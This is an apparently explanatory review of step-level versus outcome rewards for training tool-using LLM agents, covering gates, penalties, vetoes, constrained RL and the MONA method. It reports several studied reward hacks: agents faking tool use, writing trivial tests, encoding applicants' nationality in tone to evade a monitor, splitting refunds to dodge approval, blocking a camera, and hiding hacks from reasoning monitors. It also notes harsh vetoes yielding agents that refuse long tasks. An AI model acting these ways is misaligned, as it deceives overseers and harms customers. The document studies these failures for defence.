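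Lowering the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit. The overall score rose from 0.413 with outcome reward to 0.447, and about seven eighths of that gain came from the fine-cut task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix good and bad turns, which a single advantage for the whole trajectory can't separate. In the untrained model's fine cuts, the process judge rated 17% of turns positive and 36% negative, compared with at least 43% positive and at most 12% negative on the other task types.

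That explanation is plausible, but fine cuts are also the only tasks whose outcome score comes entirely from a language model. Both judges are Gemini models, so part of the gain could come from shared biases. The fixed weight also beat outcome reward only on fine cuts, which fits either explanation.

The main limitation is that each version had one training run, and the decaying version started from the fixed version's checkpoint at update 20. The team also chose the decay window after seeing when the fixed version went wrong. Anyone using the method on a new task would need a similar trial run, or a way to detect during training when things start to go wrong.

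### Step rewards only for successful runs

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a gate on an agent whose job is to judge. It reads two long answers to a question, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature, and then picks the better answer. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{correct}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing the right search tool and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the verdict is correct and 0 when it is wrong.

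With the outcome reward alone, the agent stopped searching, guessed from memory and got worse at judging. Without the gate, it searched far too much in both training and testing, because it could earn the tool reward even when its verdict was wrong. The gated version avoided both problems, and doubling $\lambda$ made no statistically significant difference.

The ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5 and the gated one from 0 to 1.5, so the two versions may have differed in more than the gate. Searching is also unusually valuable here. A model of the same size trained on the same data without tools averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the full system. Outcome reward alone might not produce such a lazy agent on tasks where tools matter less.

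### Penalties without bonuses

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty-only reward for tool calls alongside other rewards that can be positive. Its agents fix software and carry out command-line tasks. Each run starts with a plan divided into stages. A language model translates the plan into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and states what should be true after each stage. Programs check the conditions they can decide, and a language model judges the rest.

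The outcome $\alpha$ is 1 or −1, and so is the stage result $\beta$. The basic reward for a step is

$$r = \alpha + w\beta, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the run succeeds} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Separate programs check for pointless actions, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing. If they flag a step, its reward $r$ becomes $\min(-1, r)$.

| Step | Successful run | Failed run |
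|---|---|---|
| In a stage that met its goal | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| In a stage that missed its goal | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Flagged as pointless | −1 | −1 or −1.2 |

A pointless command therefore gets a negative reward even in a run that fixes the software. The flag never adds reward, so an agent can't increase its reward by making many acceptable calls. With this penalty alone, an agent would do best by making no calls, but the outcome and stage rewards give it a reason to act.

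The penalty protects the stage reward. Without it, an agent can get a better rating from a language model by rerunning the same test several times, which looks like diligence. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, a 9-billion-parameter agent resolved 49.4% of issues on a software benchmark instead of 56.0%. The agent trained without the penalty repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model, while the one trained with it almost never repeated them. Each score comes from one training run, so the change in behavior is stronger evidence than the 6.6-point difference.

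### Tool calls made for show

An outcome check can also pass an agent that calls tools and ignores the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. It arises when a search agent's reward covers only correct formatting and a correct answer. In one test, they replaced a search result with the single word "content", and an agent trained on that kind of reward continued as if the search had succeeded. When they gave such an agent more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages that search finds.

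Their remedy makes the agent state after every search whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it used. A citation reward checks that the passages exist and match the verdict. Since an agent could cite passages at random, a further reward tests whether the evidence matters. If the agent called a result helpful, the program swaps the cited text for something off-topic and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls:

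$$R_{\text{evidence}} = P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{real text}) - P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{swapped text})$$

If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead. This shows that the verdict depends on the text, but not that the final answer does, so another model scores how well the cited passages support the answer.

That support score has a decaying weight, which depends on the agent's success instead of the number of updates:

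$$R_{\text{answer}} = a\,R_{\text{support}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad a = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight changes. For example, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, the weight on support is 0.95 when the agent is right 20% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 80% of the time. Replacing this changing weight with a constant average slowed learning and lowered final performance. With a rule like this, a designer could skip the trial run needed to choose a decay window.

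Only part of the process reward fades, however. The total is the average of the citation, evidence and answer rewards, so two thirds of it never depends on whether the answer is right. Late in training, a wrong answer with valid citations and an evidence reward of 0.9 could receive about 0.63, while a right answer from memory would receive about 0.33. That weighting may suit a research assistant whose sources people need to check, but it would be a poor fit for an agent that issues refunds.

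Ma and colleagues' agent scored 67.2 and 78.0 on two sets of multi-step questions, compared with 61.7 and 67.4 for an agent with the same tools and the usual reward. Their agent also imitated GPT-5's runs before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may not account for the whole gap. Adding a useless tool also hurt their agent less, lowering its score on one set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of an agent with the usual reward fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

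### The case for outcome reward alone

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, argue for rewarding only the outcome, without the judge, weight and protection against exploitation that every scheme so far needs. They trained customer-service agents on 165 retail and airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer, and gave a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They argue that rewards for well-formed or successful tool calls can discourage trial and error, while an outcome reward accepts any route to the right result and gives no credit for well-formed but useless calls.

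On a newer version of the same kind of tasks, reinforcement learning raised the largest agent's success rate from 58.2% to 67.3% in retail and from 31.1% to 45.4% for airlines. As training went on, the agents also handed fewer cases to a human, the mistake B makes in the refund example. But the team never trained an agent with step rewards for comparison, so the experiment shows that outcome reward can work here, but not whether step rewards would work better.

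They also made the outcome easier to achieve by dropping the original requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. This requirement got in the way of learning to use the tools. An agent can't learn part of a job from a reward that omits it, which is one reason designers add step rewards.

The evidence mostly fits a pattern in which process reward helps more on longer runs. Outcome reward worked well in the customer-service runs, which settled at 21 to 23 turns. In the video study, outcome reward was best on two of the three task types that took 32 to 38 turns. At 65 turns, the decaying process reward scored 45% higher. Theory allows this pattern, since the data needed to learn from outcomes alone can still grow considerably with the number of steps.

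But the pattern rests on few comparisons. Narrative sequencing had the shortest runs of the four video tasks, and the decaying reward still helped there. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, argues that outcome reward can suffice for long tasks if the agent explores widely enough. In Wang and colleagues' software experiment, an agent trained on outcomes alone improved for 15 training steps but was back near its starting level by step 20, while one trained with their method improved for all 30. Each method was trained only once, and the instability may have little to do with task length.

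Length probably matters largely because it makes success rarer. If an agent has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each turn, it succeeds 64% of the time over 22 turns, 27% over 65 and 2% over 200. The chance that eight attempts all fail is nearly zero at 22 turns, 8% at 65 and 87% at 200. The video tasks were less strict than this because their outcome scores gave partial credit.

### When nearly every attempt fails

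A gate works badly when success is rare, because the step scores affect training only if at least two runs in a group succeed. If every run fails, the group provides no training signal for GRPO, just as with outcome reward alone. If one run in eight succeeds, standardizing gives it an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each, whether its reward was 1 or 1.5.

| Chance of success per run | All eight fail | One succeeds | Two or more succeed |
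|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 10% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |

An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts would therefore learn from gated step scores in only 6% of groups. This problem hardly affected Hu and colleagues, whose agent chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. With guessing alone, at least two of its five attempts per question would be right 81% of the time. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether a gate suits long tasks that an agent can't yet do.

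Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, give failed runs some credit for useful exploration but cap it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer hard questions by searching the web. A language model labels each call as new or redundant, and the reward is

$$R = 0.1\,f + \begin{cases} \max(1-\rho,\; 0.5) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.2\min\!\left(1, \dfrac{\Delta_S}{8}\right) + 0.2\min\!\left(1, \dfrac{\Delta_Q}{16}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

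where $f$ is 1 for correct formatting and $\rho$ is the share of redundant calls. $\Delta_S$ is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and $\Delta_Q$ is the same difference for calls that read a page. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.5 and a right one at least 0.5, so failure never outranks success.

Suppose two correctly formatted runs both give wrong answers. One makes six new searches, two redundant ones and eight useful page reads, which earns 0.3. The other makes two new searches and then ten redundant ones, which earns −0.1. A gate would treat these runs as equal, but training here favors the run that explored more.

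This reward raised accuracy on all four search benchmarks in the comparison, relative to a reward for format and correctness only. Accuracy rose by 6.6 and 6.8 points on two benchmarks and by less than 2 points on the others. The agent also wrote 14,500 tokens per question instead of 5,500. Some of the improvement may come from searching for longer, which the reward encourages because a failed run keeps earning credit up to 8 net new searches and 16 net new page reads.

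Wang and colleagues use the stage and tool rewards only in groups where no run succeeds or at least 75% do, because outcomes provide little guidance there. In one task, the agent failed at the first three checkpoints they examined and would have received the same outcome reward each time, but the share of stages that met their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The agent solved the task at the fourth checkpoint.

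Crediting failures brings back some of the risk that a gate removes. In a group containing only B and C, the fixed weight would favor C's padding, while penalties alone would favor B's early handover. As with *SWE-TRACE*'s rubric scores, a cap or a small weight doesn't help in groups without a success. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, if half the steps in an all-failing group belong to stages that met their goals, standardizing turns rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 into advantages of +1 and −1. Standardizing therefore gives the judge's mistakes full weight in groups where no outcome can correct them.

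Reusing an old success avoids relying on the judge. Singh and colleagues store the latest successful run for each question, and if every new attempt fails, they replace one of them with the stored run. The group then includes a success to learn from, but only if the agent has solved that question before. The method also keeps the agent close to its earlier behavior. With this method and the plain reward, the agent's answers stopped getting longer before they reached 6,000 tokens, and accuracy barely improved on harder questions.

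Tying the weight on step rewards to the success rate, as Ma and colleagues' method does, would keep that weight high while the agent mostly fails. But if the agent learns to score well with the judge without ever succeeding at the task, the weight never falls. A limit on the number of updates would at least stop such a run from training on the judge's scores indefinitely.

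## Rule violations and harm spread over several steps

In every scheme so far that mixes step scores with outcomes, success can outweigh a bad step. That is reasonable for a wrong lookup, but not for an action the shop has forbidden, such as paying a refund without checking the customer's identity. If step scores are averaged, good steps can also offset a forbidden one. A run with nineteen steps scored 0.9 and one forbidden step scored 0 averages 0.855, slightly higher than a run of twenty permitted steps scored 0.85 each.

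Giving violations a fixed negative score fails once runs are long enough. In a run of $T$ steps, the violation has to score below $0.9 - 0.05\,T$ for the clean run to be preferred. This threshold is −0.1 for 20 steps and −4.1 for 100.

### Vetoes, cost limits and rankings

The alternatives all count violations separately from quality. Let $S$ be a quality score between 0 and 1 and $C$ the number of violations in a run. A veto ignores quality as soon as there is one violation:

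$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } C = 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } C > 0 \end{cases}$$

A vetoed run scores −1 so that it gets a lower reward than a run that fails without breaking a rule. If both scored 0, a GRPO group with two such failures and one violation would have three equal rewards, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. With −1, the violation gets an advantage of −1.41 and the failures get +0.71 each.

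Constrained reinforcement learning treats violations as a cost with a limit $d$. The aim is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[S]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. In practice, training subtracts a price $\lambda$ for each violation and adjusts the price after every update:

$$R = S - \lambda C, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average number of violations in the latest runs and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty per violation changes. With a limit of 0.01, an average of 0.05 and $\eta = 1$, the penalty rises by 0.04 per update. The designer only has to decide how many violations are tolerable, which is easier than deciding how much quality would make up for one.

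But the limit applies to an average, so an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day can satisfy a limit of 0.01 and still break the rule ten times a day. That may be acceptable if the rule is about sending customers too many messages, but not if it's about paying the wrong people. GRPO's standardization also limits the effect of the penalty weight $\lambda$. If only one run in a group of eight contains a violation, its advantage approaches −2.65 as $\lambda$ grows and can't go lower. Standardizing quality and violations separately, then multiplying the violation advantage by $\lambda$, removes this bound.

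The third option is to rank runs by violations first and use quality only to break ties. This works directly for preference pairs. For a numerical reward, $R = S - 2C$ gives the same order, because a quality difference of at most 1 cannot offset a violation.

| Run of 20 steps | Mean | Veto | Cost, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Violations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation, every step 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
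| One violation, other steps 0.9 | 0.855 | −1 | 0.755 | −1.145 |
| Three violations, other steps 0.95 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.51 | −5.19 |

The veto doesn't distinguish between the last two runs. Early in training, every run in a group may break some rule. The ranking then still favors the run with the fewest violations, but the veto provides no signal.

Some recent agent rewards use these forms, mostly to discourage wasted effort. The rewards for Salesforce's Koa model and *Bench2Robust* veto repeated calls, and *SWE-TRACE* puts passing the tests ahead of its rubric. *Lean4AgenticRL*'s cap on the reward for pointless steps nearly eliminated repeated commands, so a hard penalty can remove a behavior that a program detects reliably. None of these experiments tested a rule about harm, such as a ban on unauthorized payments, so they only indirectly support using vetoes to prevent harm.

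### Violations and ordinary mistakes

If every mistake vetoed a run, the agent would get no credit for recovering, which is also the problem with training on the worst step. A veto makes sense only when the shop would reject the run even if everything else went well, and when no later step can repair the damage.

It isn't always obvious whether a wrong step is just a mistake or a rule violation. Opening the wrong customer's account in a shop is a slip, but opening the wrong patient's record in a hospital may be a breach of privacy, whether or not the agent closes it again. A judge that scores quality can't settle this, so somebody has to list the forbidden actions before training starts.

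### What false alarms cost

Violations should be rare, so even an accurate judge is unreliable when it reports one. Suppose 2% of 20-step runs break a rule, and a judge catches 90% of those runs but wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted steps, with errors independent across steps. Out of 1,000 runs, it correctly vetoes 18 and wrongly vetoes about 93, so 84% of the vetoed runs broke no rule.

The agent can avoid these false alarms by not attempting the task. Say a success earns 1, a failure or a handover to a colleague earns 0, and a veto costs $k$. If a clean attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and draws a false alarm with probability $q$, attempting the task beats handing it over only if

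$$p(1-q) > qk, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < \frac{p(1-q)}{q}$$

For an agent that succeeds half the time, the largest workable penalty is about 4.7 in 20-step runs and 1.8 in 50-step runs. Making the veto harsher to be on the safe side can therefore produce an agent that refuses long tasks. (This assumes that the judge never flags a handover.)

The judge's false alarms also cause problems for a limit on the share of runs with violations. An agent that never breaks a rule would still appear to break one in 9.5% of its 20-step runs. If the limit is 1%, the penalty for a violation keeps rising until the agent avoids whatever the judge tends to flag, which may include all payments. Raising the limit to 10% stops this but leaves room for real violations that the judge misses.

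Checking flagged runs a second time helps a lot. If a second checker, with independent errors, clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real violations, the share of vetoed runs that were clean falls from 84% to 37%. The best solution is a program that searches the log for the violation, such as a refund call with no identity check before it. If the rule is precise enough to program, this produces practically no false alarms.

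### Harm that no single step shows

Now suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above 100. One agent correctly refunds 60 to each of two customers. Another needs to refund 120 to one customer and splits it into two transfers of 60, which avoids the approval. A judge that looks at one step at a time scores all four refunds 0.9, because each is below the limit.

No aggregation rule can separate these two runs. Call the good one $\tau_g$ and the bad one $\tau_b$, and suppose that they have the same step scores $s_1, \ldots, s_T$. Then for every function $f$,

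$$S(\tau_g) = f(s_1, \ldots, s_T) = S(\tau_b)$$

The proof applies to any aggregation method whose only input is the step scores, whether it takes their minimum or feeds them to a large neural network. The Bradley-Terry probability for the pair is therefore 0.5, and GRPO gives both runs the same advantage. A veto can't separate the runs either, because their violation counts are also equal. Averaging the answers of many judges doesn't solve the problem if each judge sees only single steps.

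Several common aggregation rules (minimum, product, mean and sum) lose even more information because they don't depend on the order of the scores. If a judge scores an identity check and a payment separately, a run that pays first and checks afterward gets the same overall score as one that checks first.

The judge therefore needs to see more than the current step. If it sees the history, it can give the second transfer a 0 because of the first. A judge of whole trajectories can do the same, although such judges often missed late violations on Plan-RewardBench. For a known rule, a program that adds up each customer's refunds is more dependable. If the agent makes the two transfers in separate runs, a judge that sees only one run at a time can't catch the violation.

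### MONA

Showing the judge the history works only if the judge can recognize the harm. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove the agent's incentive to cause it. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are both necessary for the high return. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits earlier actions with later rewards. When the second transfer completes the refund, the first transfer gets credit for it.

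MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It cuts this connection, so it does the opposite of the credit assignment methods that carry a final reward back to the steps that led to it. The algorithm is short:

1. The agent runs the task with its current policy.
2. Each step gets its immediate reward $r^I_t$, if there is one.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. This gives the approval $r^A_t$.
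4. Training updates the policy with the sum of the two as the step's entire return.

$$G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k, \qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer looks ahead. But it learns an early step only if that step seems sensible to the overseer. In the refund example, the overseer would have to approve the first transfer as a way to start repaying 120. An overseer who finds half a refund odd would not approve it, even without suspecting that the agent is avoiding the limit. But if partial refunds seem routine, the overseer would approve the transfer and MONA wouldn't help.

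Approval must not depend on what happened after the step. This excludes most of the automatic step labels in mathematics, including *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the agent picks an action, MONA gives it an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. They also show that if approval equals the future return an expert policy would expect after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert in every situation. If approval equals the future return under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. Both proofs assume perfect training.

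### Three environments

The first experiment is about writing software. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The rating for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones are equally correct, and that the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones:

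| Return for writing the tests | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out small penalties for length and format. Ordinary training favors trivial tests, and the agent in the experiment learned to write them. MONA rewards trivial and thorough tests equally, so it gives the agent no incentive to become less thorough. In ten training runs per method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

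In the second experiment, the agent reviews loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. By design, cash flow predicts the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever found a mention because the agent conveyed nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the nationality label greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but not the MONA agent's, which stayed near the best possible without nationality.

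Step scores miss this kind of harm because each summary looks acceptable and the bias appears only in how the next step uses it. The monitor wasn't the cause, however. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

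The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both in and collect the reward of 1 twice. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.01 and a run has at most 50 steps, so even the slowest successful hack yields 1.5, more than any run without the hack. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera.

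The camera experiments also varied the quality of the approval. When the approval contained more random noise, the fully short-sighted agent solved the task less reliably. Counting rewards a few steps ahead restored good performance without the hack, but counting too many steps brought the hack back. Increasing the number of steps therefore moves the method from MONA towards ordinary training, though the results don't always change smoothly. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

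### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which seemed like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They present MONA as preparation for systems that people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider reward hacking detectable and fixable. This limitation may be easier to accept in a refund task than in research, since a shop seldom needs its agent to find unexpected strategies.

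MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the software task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, because an agent that puts fifty operations into one script can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2020 objection by Richard Ngo that a model trained on short-term rewards may still learn to plan ahead by itself. MONA removes the reward for such plans but doesn't guarantee that the model won't make them.

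Approval that depends on outcomes is the most important thing for designers of step scores to restrict. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result became the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. So step scores based on rollouts can bring back multi-step hacking even if training passes no reward back to earlier steps. This is awkward because such scores are the easiest to produce and often the best at predicting success.

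*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Heath repackaged the public code and checked the original team's released data for neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast but isn't independent evidence, because Heath didn't repeat the full training.

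Heath's new experiment tests imperfect approval. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. It is still unclear whether learned approval can be both safe and useful, which matters because nobody has ideal approval for a real task.

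Both of MONA's experiments with language models also had only two steps, and its longer runs took place on a grid. For a 50-step agent, the overseer would have to make 50 judgments about the future, and its errors could add up. Still, the experiments show that a language model trained on an ordinary reward can learn to coordinate two harmless-looking steps, which is enough reason to take split payments seriously.

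### Penalizing what the agent writes in its reasoning

A result from Google suggests that trying to catch such plans by penalizing any step where the agent's reasoning mentions breaking a rule can backfire. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in Google's accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that this happened by accident.

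During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, so a monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

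In a similar run in the report, where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though each condition was a single small run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), which drew attention to the passage, adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. If so, the effect might be weaker in other models.

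Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An agent's step includes its reasoning as well as its tool call, so a judge that reads the whole step and produces a training reward puts the same kind of pressure on the reasoning. It is safer to compute the reward from calls and results, and to keep the reasoning for monitors whose findings don't affect the reward. Even this doesn't guarantee openness, since the loan agent hid its use of nationality when being open would have benefited it.
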